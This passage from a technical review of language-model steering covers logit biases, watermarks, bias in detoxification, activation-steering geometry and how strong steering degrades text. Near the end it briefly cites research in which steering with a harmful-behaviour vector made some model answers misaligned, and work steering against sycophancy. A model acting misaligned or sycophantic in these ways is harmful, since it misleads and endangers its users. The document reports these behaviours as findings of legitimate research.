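Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries and $\alpha = 1$ where the document contradicted the model's knowledge. For news summaries by the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, a factual consistency score rose from 76.8 to 87.8. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a deliberately substituted answer, the share of responses that matched the document rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Models score well on NQ-Swap by repeating a false statement, so it measures adherence to the document rather than accuracy, and a user with an unreliable document would not want the same setting.

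Steering helped less when the model already used the document well. The score of the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original, unaltered questions, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model's earlier training on that dataset. They did not measure fluency or diversity directly, so it is unclear whether steering reduced either while improving faithfulness.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) criticises such methods because they often cannot adapt to the context. It describes an alternative that uses the KL divergence between the two predictions to estimate how relevant the document is at each token, with the aim of preserving diversity.

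### Token tables

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, return to a fixed bias but choose the tokens statistically. They count how often each token occurs in text with the wanted quality ($c$ times out of $N$) and in contrasting text ($c'$ out of $N'$). Leaving out a correction for rare words, the token's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/c + 1/c'}}\;\ln\frac{c/(N-c)}{c'/(N'-c')}$$

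The logarithm is positive for words typical of the wanted text. The first factor shrinks the scores of words that occur only a few times. For example, a word scores about 6.2 if it appears 100 times in 100,000 tokens of easy text and 25 times in the same amount of harder text.

At each step, the program takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, finds the 50 with the highest scores in a table, and adds a constant $\delta$ to their logits. The table's scores don't depend on context, but the program only uses them to choose among tokens that the main model already rates as likely, much as in DExperts.

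An and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels and had GPT-4o judge the level of the result. Accuracy rose from 64.7% at $\delta = 1$ to a peak of 84.5% at $\delta = 1.5$, then declined at 2 and 2.5. They attribute the decline to over-steering, which adds words that are typical of the level but fit the sentence poorly, lowering quality and making the level harder to recognise.

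Prompting alone reached 37%, close to chance with three levels, but the base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison favours the table. Three human readers confirmed the effect less strongly, recognising the intended level in 63% to 78% of texts, depending on the level. The table's perplexity was better than prompting's for reading level (8.9 against 12.0) but worse for politeness (25.9 against 18.6).

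Which tokens the table favors matters more than simply adding a bias. Shuffling the scores among tokens lowered accuracy on the reading levels by 28 to 46 points. Using the advanced-text table when the target was elementary text cut accuracy from 92% to under 10%.

### A style bias that fails early

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tested a bias that takes a little context into account. An n-gram model estimates the next token from the one or two before it by counting sequences in a body of text. Ahmed built such models from *Don Quixote*, news headlines and abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv, and used them to steer TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters:

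$$z_i' = z_i + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n \ln P_n(i \mid \text{context})$$

The weights $w_n$ are 0.1 for single tokens, 0.3 for pairs and 0.6 for triples. Every setting used the same twenty prompts, and the model always output its most likely token. The table shows the output's perplexity under the unsteered model.

| Source of the style | $\lambda = 0$ | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
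| *Don Quixote* | 43.4 | 21.1 at 0.1 | above 1,500 at 0.8, then 2,400 to 2,600 |
| News headlines | 43.4 | 900 to 1,700 at many small values | 25,000 to 27,000 |
| arXiv abstracts | 43.4 | above 6,000 from 0.15 | above 6,000 |

The only setting that helped was *Don Quixote* at 0.1, where the text also matched the book's word patterns 25% better by a similar measure. Simply asking the model to write in the style of Cervantes improved that match by 77% and lowered perplexity to 7.6.

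Ahmed attributes the collapse to the n-gram model being "context-poor". It applies the same biases after the same two tokens, whether the passage is a love letter or a list of components. The language model's own predictions can outweigh an unsuitable bias at low strength but not at high strength, and each misplaced word then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Loops arise in a similar way, because the same biases apply each time the same two tokens recur. At a strength of 0.6, one sample turned into a film script in which a character says "You're welcome" over and over.

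The average shift at each step was small even at full strength. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit, it stayed below 0.07 bits for all three corpora. Small shifts can still ruin a 256-token text because each token choice depends on the earlier ones.

The formula may be another cause. A log-probability is never positive, and according to the paper the program changes only the logits of tokens that appear in the n-gram tables. A word that follows the previous two tokens half the time in *Don Quixote* therefore loses at least $0.6 \times 0.69 = 0.42$ from its logit at full strength, while a word that never appears in the book loses nothing. If the code matches this description, steering favours words that are not in the corpus. This is consistent with the results for news, where the share of generated tokens among the corpus's 5,000 most common fell from 83% to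 45% as the strength rose to 0.9.

The improvement at 0.1 is also unreliable. One unsteered sample had a perplexity of 1.9 against an average of 43.4, so a few extreme texts probably dominate the averages. Some of the looping samples scored between 1.4 and 1.7, which is one reason to doubt perplexity as a measure of quality. The study clearly shows how quickly a badly matched bias can destroy a text, but it is weaker evidence against n-gram steering in general. A version that raised the corpus's words, or chose only among likely candidates, might fail only at much higher strengths.

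### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text, and it gives the strength of a bias a precise payoff. In the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the previous token seeds a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The program adds $\delta$ to the logits of all green tokens. A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, $G$, in a text of $T$ tokens. If a share $g$ of the vocabulary is green, the test statistic is

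$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}}$$

When half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token text contains about 100 green tokens by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked at $z = 4$, or about 128 green tokens, a threshold that wrongly flags roughly 3 human texts in 100,000. With a logit bias of $\delta = 2$, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector flagged 98.4% of its texts.

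If all tokens had been equally likely at every step, a bias of 2 would have produced about 176 green tokens. The actual count was lower because the context had nearly determined some of the words. Most of the texts that escaped detection left the model little choice of words, and passages it had memorised were typical. Program code poses the same difficulty.

A stronger bias makes such passages detectable by forcing worse words into them. Suppose "Obama" is red and the green alternatives have a combined probability of 0.05%. A bias of 2 raises that probability to 0.4%, a bias of 5 to 7% and a bias of 10 to 92%. Quality suffers mainly in passages where few words fit, because even a large bias does little harm to a sentence when several synonyms fit equally well.

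*DMark* (2025) measured the trade-off in diffusion language models, which don't have to write strictly from left to right. At $\delta = 1$, perplexity stayed below 4.5 but detection was unreliable. At $\delta = 2$, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the detector found 96.6% of watermarked texts on one dataset, and perplexity stayed below 6.5. At $\delta = 5$ and above, detection was almost perfect, but perplexity exceeded 20 in one test. With three-quarters of the vocabulary green, the detector found only 60.6% of watermarked texts at $\delta = 2$, because ordinary text already contains so many green tokens. The paper recommends making half the vocabulary green and using a bias of 2.

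A watermark can be detectable without changing the average distribution of text. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, use a pseudorandom coin flip to decide when to correct for the extra green tokens. Averaged over the random lists and flips, every token keeps its original probability, and the flips carry the signal. This works because watermarked text only has to correlate with a secret random sequence. The same approach can't work for steering towards a topic or a tone, because the purpose there is to change the distribution.

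### Who bears the cost of detoxification

Average measures can hide a decline in quality that mostly affects some users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden states at each step. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the paper's term for the comparison dialect, but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

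GeDi reweights the main model's token probabilities using a smaller language model trained to tell toxic from non-toxic text. Stronger steering widened the perplexity gap between tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. At the strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high, so the average gap in loss per token grew from about 1.1 to 6 nats.

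Perplexity on existing tweets rises sharply with each word to which a model gives almost no probability, so a factor of 400 overstates what a reader of generated text would notice. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from steered and unsteered models, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Steered continuations were less toxic, but their quality was consistently lower on prompts in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often on those prompts as on the others.

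The paper traces the problem to the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities because they attack them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the dialect and words that name minority groups with toxicity. Steering more strongly with this classifier amplifies that error along with the useful signal.

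Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar gaps by gender, ethnicity and dialect after removing toxic documents from the training data, though this is evidence about training rather than steering. When they instead filtered outputs, generating up to four texts and keeping one with a low toxicity score, the loss per token rose only slightly, by 0.09 to 0.13, across all the gender and ethnic groups.

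Welbl and colleagues warn that a model can show only a small gap in loss on texts about a group and still almost never write about that group. They prove that a filter which accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ raises the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. If a filter rejected each 50-token passage about women with a probability of 99%, the loss per token on those passages would rise by at most $\ln(100)/50 \approx 0.09$.

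After strong detoxification, most outputs that Perspective API still rated as highly toxic were harmless according to human raters, and this mismatch grew as the intervention became stronger. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of the outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further at that point would mainly remove harmless text.

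*UniDetox* (2025) reports that the results of DExperts and two other methods varied considerably from model to model. It also reports that a safety instruction in the prompt did little to reduce toxicity but significantly lowered diversity.

The toxicity table that An and colleagues built still contains bias from the data. Its 50 tokens most typical of toxic text include "black", "woman", "women" and "she" alongside the expected insults. The non-toxic list is full of digits and words such as "government", "company" and "officials". Steering towards non-toxic text with this table would favour the vocabulary of business news over ordinary words for people, and a larger $\delta$ would strengthen this effect.

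## How a steering coefficient acts inside a transformer

The effect of a given steering coefficient on the next token depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the hidden state, and on how the later layers respond to their sum. Unlike the effect of a logit bias, it has no single formula.

### Building the vector

Most steering vectors are the difference between a model's average hidden states with and without a behaviour, but researchers choose the texts for those averages in different ways.

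Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses contrastive activation addition, a method based on matched pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one gives an answer that shows the behaviour, such as flattering agreement with the user, and the other gives the opposite answer. Because they share a question, its subject largely cancels when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's.

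Taimeskhanov and colleagues had the language model Gemma 3 12B write the passages that show each of their 12 concepts. For the passages without the concept, they tried both Gemma's writing about the opposite concept and whatever the model they planned to steer wrote from an empty prompt. The empty prompt is convenient because many concepts have no clear opposite, but the steering vector may then also capture differences between Gemma's style and the other model's. Steering still worked with 10 passages of each kind instead of 500.

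The developer must also choose a layer. Raj tested every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours. The best layers were between 11 and 16 of 32 in three of the models, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

### From the steered layer to the logits

Each layer only adds an update to the hidden state, so a shift of $\alpha v$ at one layer is still there at the end. After the last layer, the state is

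$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $h$ is the original state at the steered layer and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of all later updates. The updates depend on $\alpha$ because the layers compute them from the shifted state.

The model then normalises this sum. Many current models use RMSNorm:

$$N(x) = \sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\odot g$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), $d$ is the number of entries, and $g$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry. Dividing by the length discards it, so only the direction of $x$ affects the result. Multiplying by the output matrix $W$ gives the logits:

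$$y(\alpha) = W\,N\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

Steering directly raises the probability of tokens whose rows in $W$ point the same way as $v$. The rest of its effect comes through $R(\alpha)$, which has no simple formula.

### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore start with a toy model that leaves out both the normalisation and $R(\alpha)$. It gives each context a freely adjustable vector and multiplies that vector by $W$. They make equally strong assumptions about language, in which the vocabulary splits into concepts that don't overlap and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after any context from its own concept and a single lower probability after any other context. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly.

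Under these assumptions, adding $\alpha v$ changes the probability of token $z$ after context $c$ to

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $M(z)$ is the average of $\ln p(z \mid c)$ over the contexts with the target concept, minus its average over the contexts without it. This is tilting, with $M$ as the score and $\alpha$ as the strength.

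Their running example has a vocabulary of nine letters, three each of lowercase, uppercase and Greek. Suppose each letter has a probability of 30% after letters of its own kind and 1.7% (one in 60) after letters of another kind, and that the vector points from uppercase contexts to lowercase ones. A lowercase letter is 18 times as likely after a lowercase context as after an uppercase one, so its score is $\ln 18 = 2.89$. An uppercase letter scores −2.89 and a Greek letter 0. The table shows what happens after an uppercase context such as "ABB".

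| Coefficient | Lowercase share | Uppercase share | Greek share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 44.7% | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

A coefficient of 1 makes the model continue exactly as if the context had been lowercase, because $v$ is the difference between the two kinds of context. Larger coefficients go beyond anything in the training data, much as guidance weights above 1 go beyond the conditional prediction.

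As the coefficient increases, the Greek share doubles and then almost vanishes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller coefficients than tokens inside it. The position of each peak depends on the context, so the same coefficient can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

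Most words of the target concept also become unlikely at large coefficients, because $M$ measures how much more common a word is in the target texts than in other texts, not how common it is overall. Suppose that "happy" is 10 times as likely in joyful text as in other text and "ecstatic" 100 times, and that after a neutral prompt "happy" is 200 times as likely as "ecstatic". Each unit of the coefficient multiplies the odds of "ecstatic" against "happy" by 10. The two words are equally likely at a coefficient of 2.3, and above that "ecstatic" is more likely.

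The target concept's total share, $F$, follows an S-curve:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = F\,(1-F)\,\big(\bar M_{\text{target}} - \bar M_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The last factor is the average score of the target tokens minus that of all other tokens, with both averages weighted by the steered probabilities. It is always positive, so the share never falls. The factor $F(1-F)$ is close to zero when the share is near 0 or 1, which flattens the curve at both ends.

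The third result concerns the prediction loss, or cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small coefficients, steering increases the loss by

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\;E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_c(M)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_c(M)$ is the variance of the score over the next tokens that can follow context $c$. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. In the nine-letter example, averaged equally over the three kinds of context, the loss rises by 0.008 nats at a coefficient of 0.1 and by 0.032 at 0.2. The approximation fails further out. At a coefficient of 1, it predicts 0.77 nats, but the true increase is 1.13.

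### Very large coefficients

In the toy model, as with any tilting, the top-scoring tokens eventually end up with all the probability, and the loss rises without limit. Normalisation changes this in a real transformer. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (0, 10), where the 10 carries the information from the prompt, and the steering vector is (1, 0).

| Coefficient | New state | Length | Angle to the steering vector | Cosine of that angle | Prompt's part after dividing by length |
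|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | 10 | 90° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | (5, 10) | 11.2 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | (20, 10) | 22.4 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | (100, 10) | 100.5 | 6° | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Steering never removes the 10, but normalisation divides it by an ever larger length. The later layers can't restore the balance, because each one normalises its input before computing an update, and this limits the size of the update whatever the coefficient. The term $\alpha v$ therefore outgrows both $h$ and $R(\alpha)$, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that

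$$y(\alpha) \to W\,N(v) \quad\text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The prompt no longer appears in the formula. If steering continues during generation, the model draws every token from nearly the same distribution, whatever tokens came before. The logits stay finite, so this distribution can include several words, and the loss levels off.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. To test the peaks, they tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose to a peak and then declined, and a few kept rising. The tokens usually matched the concept when the researchers steered a middle or late layer. For example, steering towards joy favoured "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", although steering towards lying favoured words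 such as "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual".

The toy model also predicts that the tokens with the highest scores win. This held for steering at the last layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. The likely reason is that the toy model omits $R(\alpha)$, which has more layers to act through when steering is applied at an earlier layer.

The evidence for the S-curve is weaker. At each strength, the paper tested 32 generated texts for each of 12 prompts, using Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. A related word counted even in a nonsensical sentence, so the curves measure how often the concept appeared, not the quality of the text. Most were roughly S-shaped, but the paper's appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and the concept of lying gave messier results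 than joy. At some strengths, the most likely token was a dash or a full stop, so the text degenerated without showing the concept.

When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the share of its texts judged evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of that early rise.

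The prediction about loss matched the measurements best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large coefficients. The curves showed no clear drop in loss at very small coefficients, though a slight one is possible in principle because real models aren't perfectly trained.

### Angle and length

The two-number example also shows that adding a vector both turns the hidden state and changes its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate these effects. If a hidden state has length $r$ and its angle to the steering vector has cosine $c$, then moving it to a target cosine $\gamma$ takes a coefficient of

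$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

when the steering vector has length 1. For the state (0, 10) and a target of 0.7, this is 9.8. It is 98 for (0, 100), which points the same way but is ten times as long, and 13.8 for (−6, 8), which has length 10 but starts out pointing partly away from the steering vector. One coefficient therefore turns different tokens of the same text by different amounts. It can even shorten a state, since adding 6 to the first entry of (−6, 8) gives (0, 8).

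Aparin and Gaintseva found that hidden states encode truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in their direction, with little information in their length. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from hidden states, on the full states, on the states rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. On sentences from film reviews, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the three probes recognised positive or negative sentiment with accuracies of 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Across seven models and four datasets covering the three concepts, rescaling never changed accuracy by more than one percentage point, and length alone did little better than guessing.

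Length can still matter to steering. In a second test, the researchers rotated the hidden states at one layer to a fixed angle and changed only their length. The table gives perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The target measure is the share of correct answers for truthfulness, and the share of positive or non-toxic texts for the other datasets.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Target measure, original length | Target measure, 20% longer |
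|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

At a target cosine of 0.7, making the state 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. But perplexity was still more than 80 times the unsteered value, and the target measure was already worse than at 0.5. At 0.3, which gave most of the benefit, the extra length made almost no difference. The result is useful for understanding steering but gives little reason to use such large angles.

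A longer state is harder for later layers to turn, even though each layer normalises its input, because the layer adds its update to the state as it was before normalisation. Turning (0, 10) to a cosine of 0.7 gives (7.0, 7.1) at the original length of 10 and (8.4, 8.6) at a length of 12. The next layer computes the same update for both because they point the same way. If that update is (−3, 1), the cosine falls to 0.44 for the shorter state but only to 0.49 for the longer one.

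This explains how a state's length can affect predictions, but not why a longer state should improve them. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more capacity for information other than the concept. But the longer state contains concept and context in the same proportions as the shorter one, so any extra capacity can only be relative to what later layers add. They also found that restoring the original length after adding a vector with a fixed coefficient changed the results very little. It is still unclear why length matters in some set-ups and hardly at all in others.

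### Rotating instead of adding

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) argues for rotating the hidden state while keeping its length fixed. Hidden states tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a coefficient tuned for one layer does not suit another, whereas an angle has the same range at every layer. Vu and Nguyen also see direction as the natural thing to control because RMSNorm discards length.

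Their method uses a fixed plane. One axis, $b_1$, is the direction of the behaviour. The other, $b_2$, is at right angles to it and comes from the main way in which that direction varies between layers. The program splits the state $h$ into its part in the plane, $h_P$, and the rest. It turns only $h_P$, to a chosen angle $\theta$:

$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

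If the hidden state's length is held fixed and the plane of rotation contains the hidden state, addition and ablation (removing a direction from the state entirely) are special cases of rotation. Ablation rotates the state to 90° from the behaviour's direction, and addition can rotate it by any angle below 180°.

The fixed plane also limits how strongly rotation can steer the model. Suppose that a state is (3, 4, 12), with length 13, and that the plane covers the first two entries. The part in the plane has length 5, so turning it fully towards the behaviour gives (5, 0, 12). Its cosine with the behaviour direction is then $5/13 \approx 0.38$, the highest that any angle can give. Ordinary addition can exceed this limit, because a large enough coefficient makes the 12 small relative to the first entry.

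This limit may be why the method did little damage. Vu and Nguyen tried every angle in 10° steps on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and scores on short versions of six benchmarks mostly stayed close to normal. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped between 160° and 280°. They used an adaptive version for these tests, which rotates only the states already pointing towards the behaviour. The plain version often made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same rotation but limits it to selected layers.

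Aparin and Gaintseva's findings do not directly contradict Vu and Nguyen's, because the two papers rotate different vectors. Aparin and Gaintseva rotate the hidden state itself at a single layer, as far as needed to reach the target angle, while Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copy that each part of a layer takes as input. Both papers support controlling the direction. But keeping the length fixed does not prevent damage by itself, since rotation to a cosine of 0.7 did severe damage at the original length. How much of the prompt's information the rotation preserves probably matters more than whether the length stays fixed.

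### Units for the coefficient

Developers usually report coefficients in raw units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes, although hidden states are longer in larger models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model in the same procedure. The paper attributes this gap mainly to how the two sets of vectors were scaled, but its formula first rescales every vector to length 1, so longer hidden states in Gemma are a likelier cause. Aparin and Gaintseva also had to search a much wider range of coefficients for Gemma. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hidden states also grow longer with depth within a single model, Gemma 2 2B, and that large coefficients did more harm in its early layers.

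The most common remedy is to express the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{r}$$

Raj takes $r$ to be the average length at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses each token's own length and tries fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With an average length, the same push is relatively weak for long states and strong for short ones, so the choice matters most when lengths vary widely. At the layer that Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of last-token lengths across prompts was 8% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

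*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear and hazard assessment in a model that handles images and text, uses the length of the steering vector as the unit instead. In the layers it steered, hidden states had lengths of about 244 to 391, but the differences between the average states with and without an emotion had lengths of only 33 to 59. A push as long as the hidden state would have been about seven times as long as these differences. This is a good argument against $\eta = 1$ but not against smaller values, since $\eta \approx 0.14$ gives the same push as one full difference. The advantage of using this difference as the unit is that a coefficient of 1 moves the average state without the behaviour exactly onto the average state with it.

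The third option is to set a target angle, which accounts for each token's starting direction as well as its length. In the two-number example, adding 5 to the first number of (0, 10) adds a fraction of 0.5 of the original length and gives a cosine of 0.45 with the steering direction. If the original difference between the means had length 2, the same addition equals 2.5 differences.

Fractions make the damage from steering easier to compare. Raj selected 56 settings, two for each behaviour in each of the four models, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between $\eta$ and the increase in prediction loss on Wikipedia text. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91.

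The benefit is much less comparable, because it also depends on the vector's direction. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answers by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length raised it by about 0.1. The effect on other behaviours also depends on the depth at which the vector is applied. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.20, steering one behaviour changed the others by an average of 3.6 points at about 42% of the model's depth, but by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the six other depths tested.

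*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a case where scaling by length failed. It multiplies each coefficient by the typical length of the hidden state, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore gave a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, where the text lost coherence. The paper attributes the collapse to the larger push, but the push was the same fraction of the hidden state's length at both layers. Layer 24 is very near the output, so few layers remain to adjust to the push.

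The same angle can also raise perplexity more in one model than in another. Turning hidden states to a cosine of 0.5 without changing their length multiplied perplexity by 8 on average across Aparin and Gaintseva's seven models, but by 19 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A fraction or an angle from another model is therefore a better starting point than a raw coefficient, but the developer still has to test it on the new model, layer and vector.

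## What strong activation steering does to text and ability

A very large steering coefficient makes a model's output nearly independent of the prompt, but the text gets worse at much smaller coefficients. Summaries are useful for studying this decline because a reader can check each one against its source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built steering vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic from pairs of contrasting texts, added them at middle and late layers, and tried coefficients from −5 to 5.

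The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 1, that a language-model judge gave 250 summaries at each strength. Positive coefficients push towards simpler language and negative ones towards more complex language.

| Coefficient | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
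| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The summaries reach their maximum simplicity at a coefficient of 0.5, with no loss of fluency. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 halves fluency and makes the summaries less simple. A coefficient of −1 produces most of the increase in complexity, and going on to −2 adds very little more while reducing fluency by more than half.

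### The usual order of failure

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline. In the first, the model invents facts that fit the steering target. For example, they steered the small model Llama 3.2 1B towards positive sentiment with a coefficient of 1.5 while it summarised a news article about criticism of Finnair's flights across Ukraine. The summary instead reported praise for the airline's efforts to reassure passengers.

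They also hand-counted contradictions of the source in 25 summaries per setting. Steering Llama 3.2 1B on sentiment raised the count from 4 to 10 at −1.5 and to 9 at 1.5, while steering it on readability raised the count to 7 and 5. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment steering raised it from 1 to 3 and 4. The counts are too small to make any single comparison reliable, but every count rose with steering. Sentiment is probably riskier to steer because making a summary of bad news cheerful requires some positive facts, whereas simplifying a summary only requires shorter words.

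In the second stage, the model repeats words associated with the steering direction. The two stages overlap, since fluency in the readability sweep had already fallen to about 0.7 at coefficients of −1.5 and 1.5.

A published example shows most of the sequence. Llama 3.2 1B summarised an article about British households' spending on energy. Without steering, it reported the main figures, such as a 17% fall in average energy use. When steered towards toxic language, it called the article "a joke" and added crude nonsense about the national statistics office. At the strongest setting, it repeated one swear word. Steering away from toxicity failed in much the same way. The summary drifted from energy bills to "the supportive and the generous expressions of the individual", and at the strongest setting it was mostly the word "and".

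Over-steered text typically first overuses words that fit the target, then drifts from the prompt, then falls into loops. Loops sustain themselves because a repeated phrase in the context makes a language model more likely to repeat it again. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that repetition can also build up over the turns of a conversation when the steering is the same at every token, so a strength that looks safe in a single reply may not be safe in a long chat.

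In the last stage, the prompt no longer affects the output and the text is noise. It loops if a single token dominates, or becomes a jumble of unrelated words if many tokens have similar probabilities.

For some target behaviours, no steering strength works without badly damaging the text. Llama 3.1 8B, which has had safety training against toxic language, wrote toxic summaries only at coefficients of 2 or more, but their quality had already dropped sharply above 1. When a prompt also asked for the target behaviour, weaker steering was enough. With Gemma 3 12B, a prompt and a coefficient of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as a coefficient of 1.5 without the prompt. The combination did more damage than steering alone at the same coefficient, so it helps only if the operator lowers the coefficient.

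### How narrow the range can be

In several sweeps, coherence dropped steeply between two neighbouring settings. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers, using a vector for harmful behaviour and 313 harmful requests. At a coefficient of 1, every answer was coherent but only one met the paper's criterion for misalignment. At 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and at 5, only 4. Someone who tested only these three values would conclude that the vector either has almost no effect or makes most answers incoherent.

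Where the drop occurs depends on the model. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered models against sycophancy and found that Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range. It wrote usable text at every coefficient tested from −2.5 to 2.5 and none at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed usable over the whole tested range. Stronger steering also had little benefit. Llama 3.1 8B was least sycophantic at −1.5, but the difference from no steering was within the margin of error.

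*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) first tested 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features by steering with a vector 0.4 times the hidden state's typical length, which its authors had found to be a good compromise between an interesting effect and coherent text. Some features tolerate stronger steering than others, so the paper then set the strength separately for each of the 40 most promising ones.

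Llama 3.1 8B Instruct behaves similarly when steered with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. It starts to mention the tower when the added vector is about half as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, and its fluency drops abruptly at about the same point. The best coefficient also varies with the prompt. When asked who it is, the model describes itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and writes gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it shows no obvious effect at 8 and mentions the tower clearly at 11.

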